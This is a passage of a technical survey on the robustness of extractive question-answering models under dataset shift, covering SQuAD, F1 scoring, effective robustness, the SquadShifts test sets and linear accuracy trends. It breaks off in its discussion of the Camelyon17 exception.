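# How well question-answering models keep their accuracy on new datasets, by adaptation method

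## The task, the adaptation methods and the measure of robustness

Question answering is a standard task in natural language processing in which a program receives a question, often with a passage of text, and returns an answer. Since about 2018, most such programs have started from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. Developers adapt the model to the task, usually with examples from a single dataset, and test it on other examples from the same dataset. In use, the model receives different text and different kinds of questions, and it usually scores lower on them.

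The size of the drop in accuracy depends partly on the adaptation method, which developers can choose. They can retrain all of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), retrain a small part of them, or leave the weights alone and put instructions or solved examples into the model's input. Comparing these methods takes some care, because researchers use the word "robust" in two senses. It can mean that a model scores high on a new dataset, or that it scores higher there than expected from its score on its own dataset. A model can be robust in one sense but not the other, and quite a lot of confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish them.

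### Extractive question answering

Most of the research uses SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, took 536 Wikipedia articles and paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each paragraph, highlighting the answer to each question in the text. That produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. The instructions encouraged workers to use their own words, and the interface blocked copying from the paragraph. Since every answer is a continuous stretch of the passage, or span, the task is "extractive": a model only has to find where the answer starts and where it ends. (A later version, SQuAD 2.0, adds questions that have no answer in the passage. Robustness research mostly keeps to version 1.1, and "SQuAD" means that version here.)

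Hugging Face's *squad ci*, a one-item sample on the model-sharing site, contains a typical example. The passage comes from the Wikipedia article on Super Bowl 50, the 2016 championship game of American football. It reports that the Denver Broncos, champions of the American Football Conference (AFC), beat the Carolina Panthers, champions of the rival conference. The question is "Which NFL team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50?" All three reference answers are "Denver Broncos", each stored with its starting position in the passage, character 177.

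The word "represented" does not occur in the passage, but a system can find the answer by connecting being a conference's champion with representing it. It can also find the answer by picking the team name nearest to "AFC", which appears one word before "Denver Broncos". Nearness to "AFC" is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts answers in the training data without being part of the task. Relying on a shortcut does not reduce accuracy while the test questions resemble the training questions, but it may fail when they do not.

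### Exact match and F1

Researchers score the answers by exact match and F1. Exact match gives a prediction a score of 1 if it is identical to any reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

F1 treats the prediction and the reference as unordered bags of words. Precision, P, is the share of the predicted words that occur in the reference. Recall, R, is the share of the reference words that occur in the prediction. F1 is their harmonic mean:

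$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose a model answers the Super Bowl question with "the Denver Broncos team". Scoring ignores "the", which leaves three words. Two of them are in the reference, so precision is 2/3. Both reference words are in the prediction, so recall is 1. F1 is then (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8, while exact match is 0.

Where a question has several reference answers, the best score among them counts, and the score for a dataset is the average over its questions. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, write this for a model f, with S the set of examples, p a passage, q a question, a¹ to aⁿ the reference answers and v the F1 of a single pair of answers:

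$$F1(f) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(p,q,(a^1,\ldots,a^n)) \in S} \max_{i} \; v(a^i, f(p,q))$$

Papers usually report the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

Both scores partly measure whether an answer follows the dataset's conventions. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answers against the others', people reached only 77.0 exact match and 86.8 F1 on the test set. Most mismatches came from inessential words, as when one person answered "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer phrase is the reference, the shorter one has precision 1 and recall 1/2, so its F1 is 0.67, though few readers would call it wrong. Members of Miller and colleagues' team reached an F1 of about 95 after practising on 500 training examples and checking themselves against the reference answers. They were probably more careful than the crowdworkers, but some of the improvement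 likely came from familiarity with how much detail a SQuAD answer contains.

The same should hold for models. A model trained on tens of thousands of SQuAD answers can learn their usual length, but one that has seen none may give a correct answer as a full sentence and lose most of the F1 for it. Its SQuAD score then understates how well it answers questions about the passage, which matters when a measure of robustness uses that score.

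### Dataset shift and adversarial editing

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, define dataset shift as the change between two related but separately collected test sets. For example, one might contain questions on Wikipedia articles and the other questions on Amazon product reviews, perhaps collected with a different crowdsourcing procedure. The dataset that supplied the adaptation examples, SQuAD in most of the studies, is in-distribution (ID). Any dataset used only for testing is out-of-distribution (OOD).

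Among the OOD sets in their study, NewsQA has questions on CNN articles, BioASQ on medical articles, and DuoRC on film plots. Natural Questions takes its questions from Google searches and TriviaQA from trivia, each with matching passages. The source of the text, the source of the questions, or both may change, so it is not always clear which change caused a drop in score.

Adversarial editing differs from dataset shift because it alters examples to fool a model. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) took SQuAD examples and appended one distracting sentence to each passage. To write it, they changed the names, numbers, nouns and adjectives in the question, invented a false answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer.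 This produced up to five candidate sentences for each question, and the attack used the one that lowered the model's score the most.

One example comes from the same Super Bowl 50 article. The question asks which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage names John Elway. The added sentence says that a quarterback named Jeff Dean wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". With that sentence added, a model changed its answer from "John Elway" to "Jeff Dean". Across sixteen models, the attack cut average F1 from 75.4 to 36.4. Human F1 fell by 3.4 points under a milder version, which adds one of the approved sentences at random instead of the most damaging one.

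This is good evidence that the models of 2017 relied on word overlap, but much weaker evidence about how a model will do on newspaper text that no one has edited to cause mistakes. Miller and colleagues tested over 100 SQuAD models on both kinds of text. A linear fit to the models' SQuAD scores explained 89 to 99 per cent of the variance in F1 on new, unedited test sets, but only 73 per cent on Jia and Liang's edited passages. Results on adversarial passages therefore cannot be assumed to hold under dataset shift.

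### The main adaptation methods

**Span-prediction fine-tuning.** Fine-tuning is further training on examples of the task, and in full fine-tuning all the weights may change. The usual recipe for SQuAD comes from *BERT* (2018), the paper on the language model of that name. The model turns each word i of the passage into a vector Tᵢ, and fine-tuning adds one vector S for the start of an answer and one vector E for its end. The probability that the answer starts at word i is

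$$P_i = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}$$

and the end has a matching formula. The model returns the span from i to j, with j no earlier than i, for which S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ is largest. In the larger BERT, S and E come to about two thousand numbers beside some 340 million existing weights, so the new layer is tiny and nearly everything that training adjusts was there before.

**Prompt fine-tuning** adds no new layer to the model. The input contains the passage, the question and the word "Answer:", and training adjusts the existing weights so that the model writes the answer as text. It is different from the similarly named "prompt tuning", which is one of the parameter-efficient methods.

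**Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains only a small set of weights, such as inserted modules called adapters or the small matrices used in LoRA, and keeps the rest frozen. Its main attraction is that it takes fewer computing resources than training all the weights. It might also improve robustness, because a model that keeps most of its pretrained weights may keep more of its general ability.

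**In-context learning** puts a few solved examples (passage, question, answer) before the new question in the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, contrasts this method, which needs only forward passes (the computation that turns an input into an output), with fine-tuning. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that the process need not involve learning a new task, despite its name, and that the examples may do little more than show the model which task to perform and what an answer should look like.

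In **zero-shot inference**, the model receives the passage and the question, perhaps with an instruction, but no solved examples. Although nothing adapts the model to the dataset, Awadalla and colleagues list this among the adaptation methods for consistency, and it is a useful end point for comparison.

Reinforcement learning can also adapt models that write their answers. Like ordinary fine-tuning, it changes the model's weights, but it rewards answers the model produces instead of training the model to reproduce reference answers.

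Results labelled "few-shot" may come from quite different procedures. In the GPT-3 paper, the term means in-context learning with a handful of examples, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Other papers also use it for fine-tuning on a small training set, which changes the weights. Awadalla and colleagues, for example, used between 16 and 1,024 SQuAD examples.

Comparing span-prediction fine-tuning with in-context learning also changes two things at once, because span-prediction fine-tuning alters the weights and marks a span instead of writing text. A span-prediction model cannot be tried zero-shot, because S and E do not exist until fine-tuning adds them. Prompt fine-tuning helps separate the two changes, since it alters the weights but still writes the answer as text. If it behaves like span prediction under dataset shift, the change of weights is the more likely cause of any difference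 from in-context learning. If it behaves more like in-context learning, the added layer is the more likely cause.

### Effective robustness

Comparing two models by their out-of-distribution (OOD) scores, or by how many points each loses under dataset shift, can be misleading.

Models that do better on SQuAD tend to do better on other datasets, so a method's OOD score can make it look robust merely because it was tested on a stronger model. The size of the drop from SQuAD to a new dataset can also mislead, because datasets are not equally hard. Miller and colleagues point out that human F1 differs by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, so a model that lost 10 points between the two would have dropped no more than people do.

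Effective robustness, a measure that Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, devised for image classifiers, gets around both problems by comparing each model with a trend. Awadalla and colleagues carried it over to question answering. They plot every model as a point, with its F1 on SQuAD along the horizontal axis and its average F1 on the other datasets along the vertical axis. The baseline trend is the line that best fits the fully fine-tuned models:

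$$\text{logit}(\text{OOD}) = a \cdot \text{logit}(\text{ID}) + b, \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here the scores run from 0 to 1. For any ID score the line gives a predicted OOD score, which one converts back from logits to ordinary F1. Effective robustness is the observed OOD score minus the predicted one:

$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{OOD}_{\text{observed}} - \text{OOD}_{\text{predicted}}(\text{ID})$$

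Fully fine-tuned models have an effective robustness near zero on average, because they define the line. A model above the line has positive effective robustness. If a new dataset is simply harder, the fine-tuned models also score lower on it and the line moves down, so the difficulty alone doesn't change a model's effective robustness.

#### Why the logit scale

Scores must lie between 0 and 100, but a straight line fitted to raw scores can predict values outside that range. Miller and colleagues found a slope of 1.36 on their Amazon test set, where BERT's baseline model scored 80.8, compared with 92.7 on SQuAD. A line with that slope through BERT's two scores reaches zero at a SQuAD score of about 33 and predicts negative F1 below that. A line fitted on the logit scale always gives predictions between 0 and 100 when converted back to scores.

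The logit also stretches both ends of the range. Going from 90 to 95 halves the shortfall from a perfect score, and covers the same distance on the logit scale as going from 50 to about 68. Taori and colleagues defend the scale partly on the ground that a gain near the top represents more progress, and partly because the scale gave them the best straight-line fits.

That second reason is empirical, and it is stronger for some datasets than for others. Miller and colleagues tried the probit, a transformation with much the same shape. The share of variance that the line explained rose from 0.89 to 0.94 on the Amazon reviews but fell from 0.97 to 0.96 on New York Times articles, where the raw fit was already very close. The choice of scale probably matters most where the models' scores spread widely, or where a weak model is judged against a line fitted mainly to strong ones.

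#### An invented example

Take a baseline trend with a = 0.8 and b = −0.9. These numbers, and the models that follow, are made up.

A fully fine-tuned model scores 90 F1 on SQuAD. The logit of 0.90 is 2.20. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 1.76, subtracting 0.9 leaves 0.86, and converting back gives a predicted OOD score of 70. The model's actual score on the new data is also 70, so its effective robustness is 0.

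An in-context model scores 78 on SQuAD. The logit of 0.78 is 1.27, which becomes 1.01 and then 0.11, giving a predicted OOD score of 53. This model also scores 70 on the new data, so its effective robustness is 70 − 53 = +17.

It helps to add a very weak model, with 30 on SQuAD and 29 on the new data.

| Invented model | ID score | Predicted OOD score | Observed OOD score | Drop from ID to OOD | Effective robustness |
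|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned | 90 | 70 | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| In-context | 78 | 53 | 70 | 8 | +17 |
| Very weak | 30 | 17 | 29 | 1 | +12 |

The very weak model has the smallest drop and a respectable effective robustness, but it is too inaccurate to be useful. A small drop and a high OOD score are different goals. Someone choosing a model for the new data today has no reason to prefer the in-context model to the fine-tuned one, since both score 70 there. The in-context model's +17 doesn't affect that choice, but it is useful to a researcher who wants to know which method has more room to improve. If the in-context model could reach 90 on SQuAD and stay 17 points above the trend, it would score 87 on the new data, though we can't tell from the formula whether it would keep that margin.

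In Awadalla and colleagues' results, for example, the model with the best SQuAD score and the best in-context model performed about equally on the OOD datasets, although their SQuAD scores differed by more than 10 points.

Because the predicted OOD score rises with the ID score, a model can gain effective robustness by getting worse on SQuAD while its OOD score stays the same. Taori and colleagues therefore defined a second measure, relative robustness, for methods meant to make a model more robust. It is the model's OOD score with the method minus its OOD score without it. They count a method as useful only if both measures are positive, which rules out a method that lowers both scores but lowers the ID score faster.

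Effective robustness is harder to interpret for zero-shot models. They have trained on no SQuAD examples, so SQuAD is not really in-distribution for them and serves only as the common horizontal axis. Fine-tuning on SQuAD raises a model's score there, partly through whatever the model learns about the length and style of SQuAD answers, and some of that gain does not carry over to other datasets. A zero-shot model may therefore lie above the trend because it handles unfamiliar text better, or because its SQuAD score never included that gain. Effective robustness has the same value in both cases, and only the OOD score shows whether the model does better on the new data.

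## Rebuilt test sets: what happens when only the source text changes

A model trained on SQuAD may score lower on NewsQA for reasons other than the switch to news articles, because NewsQA also used different crowdworkers, a different interface and a different way of collecting questions. To isolate the effect of the text, Miller and colleagues repeated SQuAD's collection procedure on four bodies of text, then tested over 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the resulting datasets.

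One of the four sources was Wikipedia again, included to check for a different problem, adaptive overfitting. Developers who keep whatever raises their leaderboard score may end up with models that suit the test questions but are no better at similar ones. By 2020, researchers had been comparing models on the same test set for almost four years, and the best models scored more than 40 F1 points above the 2016 baseline. If adaptive overfitting was common, models would lose points on any new test set, whatever text it used.

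### Building the test sets

For the new Wikipedia set, Miller and colleagues sampled 48 articles from the same list of 10,000 that SQuAD's creators had used, leaving out any already in SQuAD's training or development data. They used the text as it stood around June 2016, when SQuAD came out. Passages for the other three sets came from New York Times articles of 2015, Reddit posts of January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Newspaper paragraphs are short, so the team merged some with the paragraph that followed. For all four sets, the team selected passages to match the character lengths of SQuAD's.

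The crowdworkers saw the same instructions and interface as SQuAD's, needed the same qualifications, and earned $9.60 an hour, the same rate after adjusting for inflation. One worker wrote and answered the questions on each passage, and at least two others answered the same questions. The team made two small changes to the original procedure. It recruited directly on Amazon Mechanical Turk, because the platform that SQuAD's creators had used to reach workers no longer existed, and it gave each worker at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article.

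This produced between 7,938 and 10,065 questions per set. Hugging Face hosts all four under the name SquadShifts, with a licence that allows reuse.

For the human baseline, three of the authors completed their 500 practice questions, then answered about 1,000 questions from each new set and from SQuAD's development set.

### Adaptivity, distribution and generalization gaps

Let S be the original test set and D the distribution behind it, meaning all the questions that SQuAD's procedure could have produced. S′ and D′ are the same things for a new test set. L is a model's loss, which is higher when the model does worse (100 minus F1 would do). The difference between the two test sets then splits into three parts:

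$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the effect of tuning models to the old test set. The second is the distribution gap, the effect of changing the kind of data. The last is the generalization gap, the random variation from sampling the new questions. This gap is small with thousands of questions; the confidence intervals on the new Wikipedia set average ±0.6 F1.

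No one can observe L on a whole distribution, so the split is only useful with the right test sets. On the new Wikipedia set, D′ is almost the same as D, so the distribution gap is close to zero and adaptive overfitting is the main thing that could lower the scores. If results on the Wikipedia set show that the adaptivity gap is small, the other three sets can be used to measure the distribution gap.

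Models scored on average only 1.5 F1 points lower on the new Wikipedia set, and 95 per cent of them were within 2.7 points of their old score. Plotted against the old scores, the new ones followed a straight line. If developers had been overfitting to the old test set, the line should have flattened towards the top, because gains on that set would at some point have stopped carrying over. Models also scored about the same on SQuAD's development set, whose answers are public, as on its test set, except for three whose developers had trained them on the development set.

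The line has a slope of 0.92, so the best models lost slightly more than the weak ones. XLNet, the top entry, fell from 95.1 to 92.3, while an implementation of BiDAF, a design from 2016, fell only from 77.2 to 76.5. Mild overfitting is an unlikely explanation, though it could produce this pattern, because the three authors also lost 2.7 points on the new Wikipedia set without having tuned their answers to the SQuAD leaderboard. The new reference answers are probably a little less consistent than the old ones, which lowers the highest scores most. When the team removed faulty questions and answers by hand, models gained an average of 0.86 points on what remained.

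The new Wikipedia set can also be used to correct the other results. BERT-Large, a standard fine-tuned model, scored 92.7 on SQuAD, 90.8 on the new Wikipedia set and 80.8 on Amazon reviews. Its score dropped 11.9 points on Amazon, but it dropped about 1.9 points even when the text was still Wikipedia, so the change of text accounts for about 10 points.

### Model and human scores on new text

The slope and R² below describe the straight line fitted to the models' F1 scores, with SQuAD on the horizontal axis. R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that the line explains.

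| New test set | Average model drop (F1) | Average human drop (F1) | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

Most of the human drop on Reddit and Amazon seems unrelated to the change of text, because people scored only 0.2 or 0.3 points lower on those sets than on the new Wikipedia set. Models scored about 12.5 and 16 points lower. On the New York Times, people scored 2.6 points higher than on the new Wikipedia set and models about 2.3 points lower, so even the mildest change of text may have affected models more than their 3.8-point drop suggests. The small differences are uncertain, because the human scores come from three people and every score has a margin of error of a point or more, but the gaps between people and models on Reddit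 and Amazon are much too large for that to matter.

The human scores rule out the simplest explanation for the models' lower accuracy, that questions on reviews and forum posts have no clear answers. They are less conclusive about what the models lack, because the authors had presumably been reading newspapers, forums and product reviews for years, so this text was more familiar to them than to a model trained on SQuAD.

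Models with similar SQuAD scores can also lose very different amounts of accuracy on new text. Two leaderboard entries built on XLNet scored 95.1 and 94.9 on SQuAD. On the New York Times set, the model that scored 94.9 lost 2.2 F1 points, while the other lost 10.7 F1 points and about 40 exact-match points. Replacing unusual characters and punctuation did not remove the larger drop. Since exact match fell so much further than F1, that model was probably finding the right part of the passage but marking the wrong boundaries.

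### What a slope above 1 means

A slope of 1.36 means that two models one point apart on SQuAD are, on average, 1.36 points apart on Amazon reviews. Progress on SQuAD therefore carried over to other text, and the drop on Amazon shrank as models improved, from 21.0 points for BiDAF to 11.9 for BERT-Large.

The newer models lie near the same line as the old ones, so they do about as well on Amazon as their SQuAD scores predict and have not gained effective robustness. Part of the narrowing comes from the scale. BiDAF had 23 points left to gain on SQuAD and 44 on Amazon, so the Amazon score has to rise faster if both are to approach 100. On the probit scale, which stretches the top of the range, all four slopes are below 1 (0.83, 0.89, 0.84 and 0.95, in the order of the table). Progress on Amazon reviews was therefore faster than on SQuAD when measured in percentage points, but slower on the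 probit scale.

Models that improved along this line would still score below people on Amazon. A line with slope 1.36 through BERT-Large's scores gives about 84 on Amazon for a model that matches the human average of 95.1 on SQuAD, while people scored 92.1 on Amazon.

The line fitted less well on Jia and Liang's edited passages. Picking the most damaging sentence for each model gives each one a slightly different test, but this doesn't seem to fully explain the scatter. In the milder version, which uses a random sentence, the line explained only 79 per cent of the variance, less than on any of the unedited sets.

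### Answer types, reasoning and passage length

Changing the source text might have changed the mix of questions. For example, reviews have more answers that are adjective phrases, and newspaper articles have more that are people. If models were always worse at some types of answer, they would score lower on a test set with more of them, even if the text itself were no harder.

Miller and colleagues tested this by averaging a model's SQuAD scores on each answer type, weighted by how common each type was in the new set. In their illustration, a model that scores 100 on noun phrases and 75 on places averages 87.5 when the two are equally common, and 82.5 when 30 per cent of answers are noun phrases and 70 per cent are places. On Reddit, this method predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points, but the actual average loss was 14.0. Weighting instead by syntactic divergence, a measure of how differently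 the question and the answer sentence are built, predicted a loss of 1.9 points.

They also labelled 192 questions from each set by hand for the type of reasoning required. Matching the question's wording to the passage's required world knowledge in 8.3 per cent of questions in SQuAD, 20.3 per cent on Reddit and 18.8 per cent on Amazon, but reweighting by type of reasoning explained virtually none of the drop. Small differences in the number of words and sentences per passage did not explain it either. Badly written questions were also not the explanation, since cleaning the Amazon set by hand changed the average score by less than a tenth of a point.

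Reweighting can only detect a change in the mix of questions, because it assumes that a model does equally well on the same type of question, such as questions about people, in any source. It cannot detect whether those questions are harder in a rambling Reddit post than in an encyclopedia article. The results therefore narrow the explanation to something that makes questions of the same type harder in the new text, but they don't identify it. One clue is that models lost less accuracy on questions where all the crowdworkers had given the same answer.

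The study has no similar check on answer length. One would have been useful because exact match fell further than F1 (24.8 points against 17.4 on Amazon), so some of the loss may come from models marking too much or too little of the right phrase.

### What the design leaves out

The experiment isolates the source text about as well as possible, but the questions also change because workers wrote them after reading the passages. A question about a frying pan differs from one about a Roman emperor in more than its source. But the style of questioning stays the same, so the results don't show how a model handles questions from people who haven't seen the passage, such as search queries.

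The experiment also provides little evidence about adaptation methods, because nearly all the leaderboard models had trained on SQuAD in the ordinary way. One apparent exception is UnsupervisedQA V1, which, judging by its name, did not learn from SQuAD's reference answers. It scored 54.7 on SQuAD and 49.8 on Reddit, a drop of 4.9 points, while a model that scored 64.0 on SQuAD dropped 15.8 points to 48.2 on Reddit. The smaller drop would be expected if part of what models learn from SQuAD is of no use elsewhere, but this evidence comes from a single weak model.

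The team also tested five models trained on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. The best, Delphi, had nearly the same SQuAD score as SpanBERT, which was trained only on SQuAD (94.7 and 94.6). Delphi scored 88.0 on Reddit and 87.7 on Amazon, about three points higher than SpanBERT on each. Several of the other models stayed close to the trend for models trained only on SQuAD, so more varied training data helped only in some cases.

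Later fine-tuned models show much the same pattern. *Generative Data Augmentation using LLMs improves Distributional Robustness in Question Answering* (Ghosh Chowdhury and Chadha, 2023) reports results for RoBERTa-base, a successor to BERT, trained on SQuAD. The model scored 90.4 on SQuAD, 89.4 on the new Wikipedia set, 86.4 on the New York Times, 80.1 on Reddit and 79.9 on Amazon. Adding passages written by GPT-3.5, and questions generated from them, to the training data raised all five scores, which the authors count as better robustness. But the gain was 2.3 points on SQuAD and only 0.4 on Amazon. A slope of 1.36 would predict a gain of about 3 on Amazon, so the model's effective robustness on those reviews fell even though its accuracy rose.

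The four sets later became part of a testbed of over 350 models that does include in-context learning. More recent comparisons with prompted models have tended to use other data. In *Question*, Fischer, Fürst and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B a prompt with one solved example. It reached 73.7 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, below the 82.4 of a fine-tuned RoBERTa. But it beat all three of their fine-tuned models on three of five other datasets, using 1,000 questions from each. This is consistent with prompting losing less accuracy under dataset shift, but Llama has over 500 times as many weights as that RoBERTa, so its size may explain the result as much as prompting does.

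The recent study closest in design to SquadShifts, *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025), keeps the questions fixed and changes only the passages. Wu and colleagues used Wikipedia's edit histories to find other versions of passages from SQuAD and five more datasets, keeping those that still contained the answer. They tested eight open models of up to 13 billion parameters zero-shot on these versions, leaving out questions that a model could answer without the passage. They then measured each version's similarity, on a scale up to 1, to the text of the same article in the model's pretraining data.

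Accuracy fell as the passages became less similar to the pretraining text. On SQuAD 2.0 it fell by an average of about 8 percentage points for each 0.1 drop in similarity, and on HotpotQA, which requires combining several passages, by about 2.4 points. Wu and colleagues checked human accuracy on four of the datasets and found no consistent decline, so the edits had not simply made the questions unanswerable. The models are small by current standards, and larger ones may be less sensitive. Still, the result complicates using SQuAD as a horizontal axis for zero-shot models. These models were not trained on SQuAD's questions, but their pretraining data probably included its passages, which may account for some of their SQuAD score.

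Leakage of the SquadShifts questions themselves into pretraining data is a smaller concern. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an analysis of large pretraining corpora, checked four corpora for benchmark questions and reports overlap of at most 0.04 per cent for the Wikipedia, New York Times and Amazon sets. Models pretrained on those four corpora are therefore unlikely to have memorised the answers.

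## How far in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy

Effective robustness measures a model's distance from the baseline trend, so it means little unless fully fine-tuned models lie close to a line. They did on the rebuilt SQuAD sets, with a different slope for each source of text. The idea that in-distribution (ID) accuracy predicts out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy comes from image classification, where researchers have tested it on thousands of models and found some cases where it fails.

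### From image classifiers to question answering

An early example came from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set and found that accuracy on it was close to a linear function of accuracy on the old one. They noted that a mixture of easy and hard images could produce this pattern. Suppose every classifier makes five times as many errors on hard images as on easy ones. If the new test set has more hard images, every classifier's error rate rises by the same factor, so the results fall on a straight line. Recht and colleagues offered the mixture only as an illustration. If something similar explains the linear trends on the rebuilt SQuAD sets, answer type and reasoning type alone don't determine which questions are hard, since reweighting by them explained little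 of the drop.

Taori and colleagues looked for the same pattern on ImageNet, a much larger photographic benchmark. They tested 204 classifiers and fitted a line on the logit scale to the 78 with ordinary training. The line explained practically all the variance on a rebuilt ImageNet test set, 95 per cent on ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, and 83 per cent on a set of video frames whose categories match ImageNet's poorly. The main exceptions among accurate models were some classifiers trained on far more data, and they were only slightly above the line. One trained on a billion Instagram images was 1.5 points above it, but another trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below.

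The pattern changed on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. Models weaker than the ResNet-50 scored near chance, and accuracy rose steeply among stronger models, so the plot bends. A test set built from one model's mistakes therefore gives a different trend from one collected without reference to any model.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) ran the largest study of this kind in *Accuracy on the Line*, using more than 3,000 models. For each pair of datasets, they trained many models on the first, tested them on both, and plotted the two accuracies against each other on the probit scale.

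| Change of dataset | R² on the probit scale | Models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 to images from another source (CINIC-10) | 0.991 | 949 |
| ImageNet to a rebuilt test set (ImageNet-V2) | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, to later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, to new cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs, to new cameras, models without pretraining | 0.536 | 63 |

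On CIFAR-10, older methods such as nearest neighbours and logistic regression lay on the same line as modern neural networks. Changing a model's size, stopping its training early, or training it on as little as 1 per cent of the data moved it along the line but not off it. If question answering works the same way, a model fine-tuned on a few hundred SQuAD examples should score lower on both SQuAD and the new data, and its effective robustness should still be near zero.

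Unlike these, the lines on the rebuilt SQuAD sets plot F1 instead of accuracy, and they include many models that started from pretrained language models, whose training text may resemble the new test sets.

### A Gaussian model of the line

Miller and colleagues also showed that a line on the probit scale follows from a simple model of the data. The probit of an accuracy is Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An accuracy of 50 per cent has a probit of 0, 84.1 per cent a probit of 1, and 97.7 per cent a probit of 2.

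In the model, each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a vector x of d features. Within each class the features follow a normal distribution, with mean yμ and the same variance in every direction:

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu, \; \sigma^2 I)$$

A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x, so it is right whenever y(θ·x) is positive. That quantity is normal, with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖. The classifier's accuracy on the original distribution D is therefore

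$$\text{acc}_D = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_D) = \frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}$$

In the new distribution D′, the class means and the spread both change:

$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma$$

Here α stretches or shrinks the original difference between the classes, Δ is a random direction of length 1, β is how far the means move in that direction, and γ rescales the spread. Putting the new values into the formula for accuracy gives

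$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D'}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_D) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma} \cdot \frac{\theta \cdot \Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term varies between classifiers, because it depends on the angle between θ and Δ. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed vector, so this term is close to zero. Miller and colleagues' theorem makes that precise. With probability at least 1 − δ,

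$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D'}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_D)\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

One simulation used d = 100,000 features, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1. An accuracy of 90 per cent on the original data has a probit of 1.28. Multiplying by α gives 0.90, which corresponds to about 81.5 per cent accuracy on the new data. If σ is 1 and δ is 0.05, the bound allows an error of about 0.1 percentage points either way. With 10 features, it would allow an accuracy anywhere from 68 to 91 per cent.

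Some of the model's assumptions look wrong for question answering, but that may matter little. The model has only two labels, while a span-prediction model chooses among many spans. However, the accuracies of image classifiers with ten or a thousand classes also fall on straight lines, and in the simulation nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the line even though they are not linear.

The assumption about variance is more worrying. The linear relationship still holds with unequal variances if the covariance of the new data is a scaled copy of the old one, but generally not otherwise. To check this on real images, Miller and colleagues added two kinds of random noise to CIFAR-10. The linear fit had an R² of 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in all directions, and 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the images. A change from Wikipedia to Amazon reviews probably affects some kinds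 of variation, such as spelling and tone, much more than others, so I would not expect the covariance of the reviews to be a scaled copy.

For language models, the hardest assumption to accept is that Δ is independent of the classifier, because their pretraining text may already include product reviews and forum posts. Miller and colleagues note that such pretraining could put a model above the line. Independence also fails when someone picks the change that most lowers a particular model's accuracy, as Jia and Liang did in their attack on SQuAD passages. In that case, the data model no longer predicts a line.

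Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, reach a similar result without assuming normal distributions. They assume that two models give the same prediction more often than their accuracies alone would imply, and prove that a linear trend follows unless the shift is large. Language models fine-tuned on the same SQuAD examples plausibly meet that condition. It is less clear whether a fine-tuned model and a prompted model do, since they may make quite different mistakes.

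### Weak, missing and reversed correlations

The best-known exception is Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of breast tissue images whose OOD images come from a hospital not in the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95 per cent ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent on images from the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

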